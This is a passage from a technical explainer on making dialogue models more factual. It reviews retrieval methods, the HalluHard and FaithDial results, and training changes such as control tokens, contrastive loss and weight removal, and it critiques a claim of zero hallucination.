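| Zidane, 1977 | 0% | 24% |

RAG-Token gives almost half of the probability to replies that neither passage supports. But averaging at every word lets a reply draw on several passages, for instance to compare the two players.

In Fusion-in-Decoder, the encoder processes each passage separately, together with the conversation. The decoder, which writes the reply, then attends to all the results at once. Because it makes a single prediction for each word, it can learn to take a name and a year from the same passage, though the design doesn't guarantee this.

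Fusion-in-Decoder doesn't use the search probabilities, so the loss on the reply can't improve the search. Shuster and colleagues solved this by training the query network with RAG, then transferring it to Fusion-in-Decoder. On familiar topics, this raised Knowledge F1 from 22.5 to 30.0.

### Fewer false statements

To test whether retrieval made replies more accurate, Shuster and colleagues had researchers in their own lab judge 100 replies from each model, all on Wizard of Wikipedia topics outside the training data. The judges saw the conversation, the human's reply, the passage that reply was based on, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They decided whether each model reply made sense, was engaging, contained some correct information, and contained anything false or mixed up. The main results, in percent, are below. Every model was built on BART.

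| System | Passages | Hallucinated | Some correct information | Engaging | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 94.9 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 93.2 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| RAG, turns handled separately | 5 | 21.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9 | 96.1 | 78.0 | 90.1 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 87.6 |

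Retrieval made replies both more accurate and more informative, which changing the sampling settings seldom does. When a speaker asked for a favourite Elvis Presley song, BART without retrieval answered "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, and dated it to 1999. Fusion-in-Decoder, which uses retrieved passages, answered "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly added that it came out in 1956.

The drop from 68.2% is far too large to be chance, even with 100 replies per model. It might be somewhat smaller with outside judges, since these judges worked in the lab that built the systems. They counted only false statements, not unsupported ones, so the passages probably fully supported well under 90% of the replies.

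RAG-Sequence and Fusion-in-Decoder differ by less than two replies in 100, so the study doesn't show which is more accurate. RAG-Token's higher rate fits the Henry and Zidane example, but its difference from RAG-Sequence could also be due to chance.

### Why more passages can hurt

Giving Fusion-in-Decoder 25 passages instead of five raised its hallucination rate from 7.9% to 19.8%, and fewer of its replies contained any correct information. This is probably because most of the extra passages were irrelevant. If the best passages are usually near the top of the list, the next 20 mainly add names and dates from unrelated topics, and the decoder can attend to all of them.

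The automatic scores support this. On familiar topics, Fusion-in-Decoder's Knowledge F1 fell from 27.7 with five passages to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, the last of which is lower than BART's score without retrieval. RAG-Sequence stayed at about 28 regardless of the number of passages, because it never mixes passages within a reply and gives little weight to low-ranked ones.

A developer therefore can't make up for a poor ranking by retrieving more passages. However, these models had a few hundred million parameters, and a larger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant ones.

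### The cost to conversation

Shuster and colleagues conclude that "factuality does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability". They describe the losses in engagingness as slight and attribute them to models that relied too heavily on the retrieved text. They treat word overlap with the human replies as a rough measure of engagingness, and found it was similar with and without retrieval.

Their own results only partly support this. RAG-Sequence's engagingness fell by 14.3 points, which is neither slight nor likely to be due to chance. Word overlap with the human replies is also a poor measure of engagingness, as the two had a correlation of only 0.1 across the models tested. Knowledge F1 had a correlation of −0.95 with hallucination and −0.66 with engagingness. Models that stayed closer to the human's passage tended to make fewer false statements, but the judges found them less engaging.

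The conclusion describes the other systems more fairly. Fusion-in-Decoder's 7.5-point loss with five passages could be due to chance, and its replies were the most consistent. The system that handled turns separately generated one reply from the latest turn and another from the earlier conversation, then chose between them. It was about as engaging as BART alone and hallucinated less than a third as often.

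Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come with little loss of engagingness, while the rest may come with a greater loss. The more engaging of the study's eight retrieval systems tended to hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.66, though eight systems are too few to be sure. RAG-Sequence may become less engaging in the same way as a wide beam search. Shuster and colleagues suggest that comparing more candidate replies helps it find ones that match the passage closely but sound less like conversation.

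### Assistants with web search

*HalluHard*, a benchmark from February 2026, tests whether web search solves the problem for much larger models. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). A language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

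The benchmark's questions are harder than most Wizard of Wikipedia topics. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. For the first three subjects, the researchers sampled 100 conversations and up to five claims from each answer. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference doesn't exist or has wrong details, or if the source doesn't fully support it. For programming, the whole answer fails if it contains even one invented package, function or argument.

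An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini searches the web for each cited source in up to five rounds. It can open full web pages and PDFs, and it selects about 1,500 words from them to compare with the claim. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of support decisions.

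The 87.9% agreement with people may overstate the judge's reliability. Most models' research claims failed more than 80% of the time, so a judge that rejected everything might also have agreed with people fairly often. The sample was also small, and the judge can wrongly reject a claim if the words it selects leave out the supporting sentence. The judge is probably accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but not differences of a few points.

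The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
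| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most with research and medical questions, where the details often appear in a single document. It did not help Opus with programming or GPT-5.2 with legal cases, although both small increases could be due to chance.

*HalluHard* asks about obscure material and counts a true claim as a failure if its citation doesn't support it, while Shuster and colleagues counted only replies with false or mixed-up content. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that assistants in 2026 were worse than BART with retrieval in 2021.

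The models are also about a year old, and rates on this benchmark were falling quickly. Without search, GPT-5 thinking, from August 2025, averaged 64.8%, and GPT-5.2 thinking, from four months later, averaged 53.8%. Newer assistants may well do better, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the rates.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

With search, Opus's share of false references on research questions fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the text they cited. For GPT-5.2, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

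Search improved the content of the models' claims as well as their references, though much more for Opus than for GPT-5.2. A claim with an invented reference usually fails both the reference check and the content check, so the effect on content is clearer among claims with real references. Among those claims, search lowered the hallucinated share from about 74% to 24% for Opus and from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

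Part of the difference may come from the choice of sources. Opus cited more encyclopaedias, and GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only an abstract or a search snippet. Opus may have picked sources it could open, so the difference does not necessarily show that it read better.

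Unsupported claims about real papers are harder for users to catch than invented references, because checking that the paper exists does not reveal the error. In one example from the benchmark, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time.

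### Why errors come back in later turns

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal, research and medical questions. The researchers think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, such as references to papers that don't exist.

To check this, they counted how many of the false references from the first turn appeared again later in the research conversations:

| Model | False references in turn 1 | Repeated later | Share |
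|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Repetition clearly happens, but in most models it is too rare to explain much of the increase. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, and a model is less likely to know a paper's exact results than its general topic. In programming, rates fell in later turns. The researchers suggest that a model has more chances to invent a function when asked to build something than when later asked to fix one line.

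An experiment could separate these explanations by correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up question. If the rate on the second answer fell sharply, earlier errors would be the main cause. If it barely changed, the follow-up question would probably be too hard.

Retrieval can also spread errors when a system searches from the whole conversation, because the query then includes the model's own replies. If the model confuses Henry with Zidane in one turn, the next search may return passages about Zidane that seem to confirm the mistake. Neither study measured this, but the risk is a reason to give the user's words more weight than the model's when forming a query.

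### When the search has done its job

Retrieval mainly supplies knowledge that a model lacks, so it helps most with obscure subjects. These are also subjects on which a model may fail to detect that it lacks the answer. In a separate *HalluHard* test with short questions, models declined to answer more often when an artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but little known. *HalluHard* suggests that real but obscure items leave faint traces in the training data, which make a model more likely to guess. An assistant that decides when to search might therefore skip the search for these items.

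Even a relevant passage can cause errors if it also contains irrelevant details. Yu and colleagues designed their decoding method to correct for this. At each step, it picks the word *w* with the highest value of

$$p(w \mid x, k, y_{<t}) - \lambda_t\, p(w \mid q, k, y_{<t})$$

where *q* is the other speaker's last message without the rest of the conversation. The subtraction penalises words that the passage makes likely regardless of what the speakers have been discussing. They report that this reduced hallucinations in Chinese dialogue models without seriously harming the conversation. But λ shrinks by 70% with each word, so that the subtraction doesn't garble the reply. The method can thus steer a reply towards the right topic, but it has almost no effect on a date that comes ten words later.

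More capable models don't necessarily follow their passages more closely. Shuster and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a family of dialogue models, and found that Knowledge F1 with retrieval fell from 23.9 to 20.2 as the model grew from 90 million to 3 billion parameters. They suggest that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the retrieved text. Roig's tests also suggest that better retrieval alone would not be enough, because some models that were good at finding facts in a document still made up answers when the fact was missing.

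In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues find that language models often add unsupported or contradictory information even when they have relevant text. Their work draws on a public leaderboard that the company Vectara has run since 2023.

A developer can tell retrieval errors from generation errors by giving the model a passage that a person has checked. If the errors disappear, the search was returning poor passages, and better ranking or fewer passages may help. If the model still gets a date wrong, for example, it is misreading the passage or relying on its weights. Some additions would remain however good the search was, such as "I really like 'Heartbreak Hotel'", which opens Fusion-in-Decoder's answer about Elvis.

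## Changing the training data and the training objective

Some unsupported statements persist even when a model is given the right passage, because the model learned to write them during fine-tuning. Developers can correct the replies in the training data or change the training objective. If they start from a capable chat model, they can also skip fine-tuning and rely on a prompt.

### Whether to fine-tune at all

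Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The prompted models kept their original weights. These are the results on Wizard of Wikipedia when the models had the passage that the human wizard chose:

| | Perplexity | Refers to the conversation | Appropriate | Knowledge F1 |
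|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 24.4 | 90% | 85% | 25.9 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 80% | 65% | 76.2 |
| Mistral, prompted | 9.8 | 90% | 70% | 26.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 5.2 | 80% | 65% | 68.4 |
| People | – | 80% | 85% | 37.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered perplexity in all four kinds of dialogue that the study covered, which is unsurprising because perplexity is the training loss in another form. The human judges, whose ratings are in the middle two columns, did not consistently prefer fine-tuning. They did rate the fine-tuned Mistral higher than the prompted one on both questions when the models received three retrieved passages instead of the wizard's.

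The human evaluation percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 replies per condition. A 10-point gap would then be a difference of two replies, and any gap under about 25 points could easily be due to chance.

The judges also gave reasons for their negative ratings. On Wizard of Wikipedia, fine-tuning introduced a few generic replies, slightly reduced hallucination in Llama 2 and increased it in Mistral. Each of these changes may reflect a difference of only one or two replies. The judges counted a reply as hallucinated only if it was inconsistent with the conversation so far, so the result is weak evidence of how faithful the replies were to the passage.

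The copying is much clearer. Replies from both fine-tuned models overlapped with the passage about twice as much as human replies did, while replies from the prompted models overlapped less than human ones.

Fine-tuning had larger effects on other kinds of dialogue. In small talk without a source text, the share of Llama 2's replies that referred to the conversation fell from 85% to 45%. In customer-service conversations where the model was given the right document, its share of appropriate replies rose from 45% to 85%. Fine-tuning may therefore help most when the example replies all serve a similar purpose.

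### Rewriting the example replies

After the audit that found unsupported content in most Wizard of Wikipedia replies, Dziri and colleagues had ten trained crowd workers correct part of the dataset. The workers replaced unsupported content with content from the passage, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy. They also added facts to generic replies and rewrote replies that copied the passage so that they responded to the other speaker.

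In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the wizard has ever had a broken heart, and the passage defines the term. The original wizard answered, "I did last year when I broke up with my girlfriend". The corrected reply begins, "I have not. I'm a machine and I can't feel pain", and then paraphrases the definition. The passage doesn't support the claim to be a machine either, but the rules allow it because the wizard now plays a bot.

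The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 conversations with 50,761 turns. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speakers' turns, because these sometimes no longer made sense after a correction. In a check of 500 corrected replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original dataset.

In human evaluation, training T5 on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia more than halved its hallucination rate. It also raised ratings for engagingness from 1.72 to 2.33 on a four-point scale and for cooperativeness from 2.97 to 3.63. Faithfulness and conversational quality do not usually improve together. FaithDial's ban on copying and its instruction to keep the conversation going probably explain much of the joint improvement.

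However, the gain in engagingness may be smaller than it looks. The judges rated only faithful replies, and the livelier remarks of a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia often appear in hallucinated ones.

FaithDial-trained models also hallucinated less on the other two standard datasets, but they were less cooperative than models trained on those datasets, scoring 3.07 against 3.53 on Topical-Chat and 3.29 against 3.43 on CMU-DoG. They were also less engaging on Topical-Chat (2.20 against 2.56). According to the paper's text, they were less engaging on CMU-DoG too, but its table shows they were more engaging (2.14 against 1.57).

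Deleting bad examples takes less work than rewriting them. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, kept only the Wizard of Wikipedia replies that avoided the first person, shared most of their words with the source passage and passed an entailment check. This left about 12,000 of 73,571 examples. An entailment classifier accepted 91.9% of the replies from a T5 model trained on them, compared with 45.1% for T5 trained on all the examples. But selecting for shared words also selects for copying, and the share of the model's words that came from the passage rose from 64% to 86%. No human raters judged the replies.

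Loss truncation automatically removes examples with unusually high loss during training, on the assumption that they are noisy. In Dziri and colleagues' human evaluation, it lowered T5's hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia data from 55.8% to 42.5%. It made no clear difference on FaithDial (24.2% against 23.2%), presumably because few bad examples were left to remove.

### Control tokens

Rashkin and colleagues also found a way to use all the examples without treating them all as models of good behaviour. Before training, a program gives each human reply three labels:

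- whether it contains a first-person pronoun such as "I"
- whether its word overlap with the passage is high, medium or low
- whether an entailment classifier accepts it as supported

The program adds these labels to the model's input as control tokens, *c*, so that the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, k, c, y_{<t})$$

The model still trains on replies such as "I absolutely love to surf", but labels before them mark them as first-person and unsupported. When the model is used, the program always gives it the labels for no first person, high overlap and entailment.

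With all three tokens, the share of T5's replies that the entailment classifier accepted rose from 44.4% to 89.4%. The first-person token alone raised it to 65.1%. This fits the audit's finding that about half of the hallucinations in the dataset were personal disclosures.

People rated 100 replies from each model on five-point scales. Control tokens raised faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 but lowered relevance to the conversation from 4.84 to 4.66. Rashkin and colleagues also tried sampling replies until one passed all three checks, with a limit of ten. Using this method with the tokens brought relevance back to 4.82 but reduced faithfulness to 4.42.

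They describe the loss of relevance as slight. Dziri and colleagues found a larger drawback when they tested the same kind of model. On Wizard of Wikipedia data, control tokens lowered hallucination from 55.8% to 44.2%, but the cooperativeness of the faithful replies fell from 2.97 to 1.97 on a four-point scale. The earlier audit, in which 42% of a control-token model's replies were copying replies, also suggests that the drawback is substantial.

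In one example, a speaker mentioned having had a tough time growing up as a redhead, and the controlled T5 model replied that red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of the human population. The ordinary model said it loved red hair, which was unsupported but friendlier. In another, a speaker asked when a chemist had made a Chanel perfume. The ordinary model said it was in the 1920s, while the controlled model repeated the whole passage about flappers and "the liberated spirit of the 1920s".

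A developer could reduce the copying by leaving out the overlap token. The entailment token alone raised the accepted share to 80.0%, with somewhat less overlap than all three tokens produced together.

### Giving more weight to words related to the passage

The ordinary loss treats a birth year and a filler word alike. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, give more weight to words that are related to the passage. They measure a word's relevance *r* by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the passage's words. The weight is

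$$w = 1 - \ln(1 - r + \lambda)$$

with λ set to 0.01. An unrelated word (*r* = 0) has a weight of 0.99, and words with a relevance of 0.64 and 0.9 have weights of about 2 and 3.2.

The paper's formula multiplies the model's logits by *w* before converting them into probabilities, although the paper describes this as scaling each word's loss. This is the same as training on that word at a temperature of 1/*w*. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.4 and another word 0.6, a weight of 2 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the correct word falls to 0.31 and its loss rises from 0.92 to 1.18. If the correct word has a probability of 0.6 instead, its loss falls from 0.51 to 0.37. Training therefore concentrates on the related words that the model still gets wrong.

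On FaithDial, the method raised T5's score on Q², the question-answering measure of faithfulness, from 70.4 to 73.3. In a human evaluation of 100 conversations, it raised faithfulness from 2.80 to 3.11 out of 5 and informativeness from 3.23 to 3.44, with almost no change in fluency. These gains are modest, and the faithfulness score of 3.11 is still only about the middle of the scale.

Word overlap with the passage also rose, from 59.2 to 65.1. Deng and colleagues count this increase as greater faithfulness, but it could equally come from copying, which they did not measure separately. A larger λ makes the weights more even. In a further test, overlap fell from 66.1 to 60.8 when λ was 0.7, and the replies became more similar to the human ones.

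A word can also be relevant to a passage without being supported by it. If a human reply adds that Thierry Henry played for Arsenal, "Arsenal" may be closely related to a passage about a French footballer that never mentions the club. The method would then train the model more strongly on an unsupported claim. This risk is lower with corrected data such as FaithDial.

### Training against wrong replies

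Contrastive training shows a model bad replies as well as good ones. Unlikelihood training also uses bad examples, but it lowers their probability directly, while contrastive training teaches the model to tell them apart from good replies. Dziri and colleagues added a contrastive loss called InfoNCE to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^{+})}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

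Here *c* is a vector for the conversation and passage, *x*<sup>+</sup> is a vector for the faithful reply, and the sum runs over that reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The loss is low when *x*<sup>+</sup> matches *c* much better than the hallucinated replies' vectors do.

Some of the hallucinated replies came from a model that was given the passage with a name or a verb changed. The altered passage about Henry, for example, might call him a Spanish coach. Other hallucinated replies were the original ones that the FaithDial workers had marked as hallucinated.

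T5 trained this way on FaithDial had a hallucination rate of 19.9%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary T5 on the same data. The paper marks this difference as significant, but it amounts to only about seven replies in 200. The effect on style was clearer, with ratings rising from 2.43 to 2.92 for rewording the passage and from 2.33 to 2.60 for engagingness.

Contrastive training is therefore the only change to the objective discussed here that doesn't visibly increase copying. One likely reason is that a reply based on an altered passage shares most of its words with the real passage. Word overlap then doesn't help the model tell good replies from bad ones, so it has to learn some other difference between them. The main drawback is the work of preparing the bad replies.

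Changing the training data reduced hallucination far more than any of these objectives did. On FaithDial, control tokens, loss truncation and contrastive training all left the hallucination rate between 19.9% and 24.2%. Training ordinary T5 on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia had already lowered the rate by almost 33 percentage points.

Other work uses wrong knowledge differently. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) applies contrastive training to a BART model that relies on knowledge stored in its weights instead of a knowledge base. In *Towards Fewer Hallucinations in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) add training examples whose knowledge contains errors of varying severity, and pair them with tactful handwritten replies so that the model learns to be cautious when its source looks wrong. They report fewer hallucinations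 on Wizard of Wikipedia, but training on a small set of handwritten replies could easily make the model's replies generic in a new way.

### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, change the model's weights after fine-tuning. The basic version, called task arithmetic, has three steps:

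1. Fine-tune a model on the dialogue data as usual, which gives weights θ<sub>0</sub>.
2. Train a copy further on hallucinated replies only, which gives weights θ<sub>H</sub>.
3. Move the original weights in the opposite direction: θ = θ<sub>0</sub> − λ(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>).

If a weight is 0.50 in the dialogue model and 0.60 after training on hallucinated replies, a λ of 0.5 changes it to 0.45. For datasets without labelled hallucinations, Daheim and colleagues paired each reply with a random passage, which worked about as well.

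Some weights matter more for hallucination than others, so elastic weight removal adjusts the subtraction for each one. It uses the Fisher information *f*, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability. This is large when a small change in the weight would greatly change the model's predictions. The new weight is

$$\theta = \theta_0 - s\,\theta_H, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda_1 f_H}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_H}$$

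where *f*<sub>0</sub> measures the weight's importance for ordinary dialogue and *f*<sub>H</sub> its importance for hallucination. A weight that matters mainly for dialogue has an *s* near 0 and hardly changes. The formula also has a side effect. It subtracts a share of the whole weight θ<sub>H</sub>, not just of the difference, so even a weight that the hallucination training left at 0.50 would shrink to 0.45 if *s* were 0.1.

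Three graduate students judged the replies of several Flan-T5 models with 250 million parameters. They rated paraphrasing as either present or absent, so the averages convert to percentages. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia:

| Method | Fully supported | Paraphrased | Cooperativeness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.3% | 19% | 1.74 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 12% | 1.58 |
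| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8% | 16% | 1.58 |
| Control tokens and elastic weight removal | 96.8% | 8% | 1.50 |
| Elastic weight removal with an abstraction model | 75.1% | 25% | 1.62 |

With elastic weight removal, nearly all of the control-token model's replies were supported, but more than 90% were substantially copied. At most about 8% could have been both supported and paraphrased, compared with up to 19% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model is the most faithful in the table, but it may have the smallest share of replies that are both supported and paraphrased.

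To counter the copying, Daheim and colleagues trained another copy of the model on replies that used many of the passage's words but in short pieces, and added its weight changes instead of subtracting them. This raised paraphrasing to 25% but removed most of the gain in support, and the remaining 2.8-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning was not statistically significant. On customer-service conversations, the same combination raised support from 89.7% to 94.7%, but paraphrasing fell from 71% to 49%.

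The method does have a practical advantage over decoding methods that run several models at once, because the finished model is the same size as the original and takes no longer to generate replies.

### When "I don't know" becomes the new generic reply

When its passage lacks the answer, a faithful model has to give a fallback reply that acknowledges this. A linguist examined 45 FaithDial conversations to see how the dataset trains models to do so. In 48% of them, the other speaker asked something that the passage couldn't answer, and about a third of the wizard's replies in those conversations were fallbacks. Half of the fallbacks responded to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions.

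Dziri and colleagues then tested models on 200 unanswerable questions. Three judges found 83.2% of replies appropriate when T5 was trained on FaithDial with a contrastive objective, compared with 33.3% when it was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. The models differ in both data and objective, but the data is the more likely cause of the gap, because only FaithDial contains many examples of declining to answer.

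But all 200 questions were unanswerable, so a model that always replied that it didn't know could also have done well. A fallback becomes a generic reply when the model gives it even though the passage has the answer. This is most likely when the model can't detect whether the passage has the answer. Fallbacks also tend to share stock phrases such as "I'm just a bot", so they can become the most probable reply, just as "I don't know" can.

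How often a model should decline to answer depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, declining with a fallback reply earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and 75% when *c* = 3. A model with a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should therefore decline all of them when *c* = 3, which avoids about 30 errors but gives up about 70 correct answers. Because of this tradeoff, a test of fallback replies should include both answerable and unanswerable questions and report a separate refusal rate for each.

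FaithDial's own fallback replies add a fact from the passage, which helps keep the conversation going. A reply of only "I can't surf" would end the topic, but the corrected reply about surfing also explains how a surfer rides a wave. If the added fact has little to do with the question, though, the reply starts to resemble one that merely copies from the passage.

### Rewarding faithful replies

Reinforcement learning scores replies the model generates, so the model also learns from its own mistakes. Quark, a 2022 method that Daheim and colleagues adapted to dialogue, samples replies from the model after each pass through the training data and sorts them into quality levels. It labels each reply with a token for its level and trains the model on the labeled replies. When the model is in use, it receives the token for the highest level.

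On Wizard of Wikipedia, people judged 93.1% of the Quark model's replies fully supported, but only 5% paraphrased the passage. The quality labels were the same entailment and overlap labels used for the control tokens, so the model may simply have learned to produce the overlap those labels specified. In customer-service conversations, it was no more faithful than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning (86.0% against 89.7%).

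FaithDial contains thousands of pairs of hallucinated replies and their corrections, which suit preference training, where a model learns from comparisons of better and worse replies. But the corrected replies also mention being a bot more often, and a model could learn to prefer such mentions instead of faithfulness. It could also learn to refuse more often, as with Olmo 3's biographies.

A 2026 system for English and Hindi uses a newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, had each model write four replies to a prompt and scored them with a reward *R*. The training then raises or lowers each reply's probability according to its advantage:

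$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The reward combined an entailment check, shared names, correct citations and several smaller terms.

GRPO had almost no effect on six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters. No overall score for citations, hallucination or factual consistency changed by more than 0.008. The models had already learned to cite during supervised fine-tuning, and if all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Pandya also suggests that the training was too short, at 500 steps, or too tightly tied to the earlier model. The result therefore shows only that GRPO had little left to improve under this reward, not that reinforcement learning can't improve faithfulness.

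### Citations and the claim of zero hallucination

Before the GRPO stage, Pandya fine-tuned the models on replies that cite a numbered passage, with openings such as "According to" and the passage's number. The data combined Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and a customer-service dataset, with machine translations into Hindi. The paper's subtitle announces that this reduced hallucination "to zero". Here are the English results for four models:

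| Model and stage | Hallucination rate | Factual consistency (0–1) | Citation F1 (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base, before training | 0.5% | 0.039 | 0.960 |
| Flan-T5 Base, final | 0.0% | 0.124 | 0.980 |
| Flan-T5 Large, before training | 7.9% | 0.075 | 0.866 |
| Flan-T5 Large, final | 0.0% | 0.096 | 0.980 |
| LLaMA 1B, before citation training | 81.0% | 0.227 | 0.287 |
| LLaMA 1B, final | 0.0% | 0.267 | 0.000 |
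| Gemma 2B, before citation training | 0.1% | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Gemma 2B, final | 0.0% | 0.110 | 0.980 |

The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of replies with unsupported claims. If that share were zero, the factual-consistency score, which comes from an entailment classifier, should be close to 1, but it is about 0.1 for the final Flan-T5 models. Flan-T5 Base had a hallucination rate of only 0.5% before any training, so its reported drop to zero is half a percentage point.

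A narrower definition of hallucination would explain these numbers. The GRPO reward applies its hallucination penalty when a reply cites a passage number that doesn't exist. If the evaluation used the same check, a reply would pass whatever it said, as long as it cited only existing passages or none at all.

LLaMA's results fit this explanation. Its hallucination rate fell to zero in English when it stopped citing altogether. Pandya attributes this to cautious replies that avoid specific claims, but one sample reply makes a specific and harmful error by confirming a restaurant booking with the reference "1ZQDOZ1A" instead of the correct "ENOALFAV".

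Gemma's consistency score fell from 0.537 to 0.110 when it learned to cite, which suggests that the citation phrases themselves may cause the classifier to misjudge replies. The low scores therefore don't prove that 90% of the replies were hallucinated. Neither measure gives a reliable hallucination rate, and the study had no human evaluation.

The sample training targets look like ordinary replies with a citation phrase added to the front. One, for example, cites a passage and continues, "yeah, stayed on the billboard hot 100's". If citation phrases were also added to the Wizard of Wikipedia replies and the replies weren't corrected, many of the examples would have taught the models to cite a passage for claims it doesn't contain.

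A citation can even become a stock phrase. In one Hindi reply that the paper marks as correctly cited, LLaMA wrote, roughly, that the passage says "I did not know that it was, about the colour black".

Pandya also tested whether citations depend on their sources by removing the cited passage and counting how many citations disappeared. About 90% disappeared for the two smaller Flan-T5 models. The fine-tuned Mistral model, with 7 billion parameters, had an overall citation score of 0.77, but none of its citations disappeared. It had learned where a citation usually goes and put one there even when the passage was missing.
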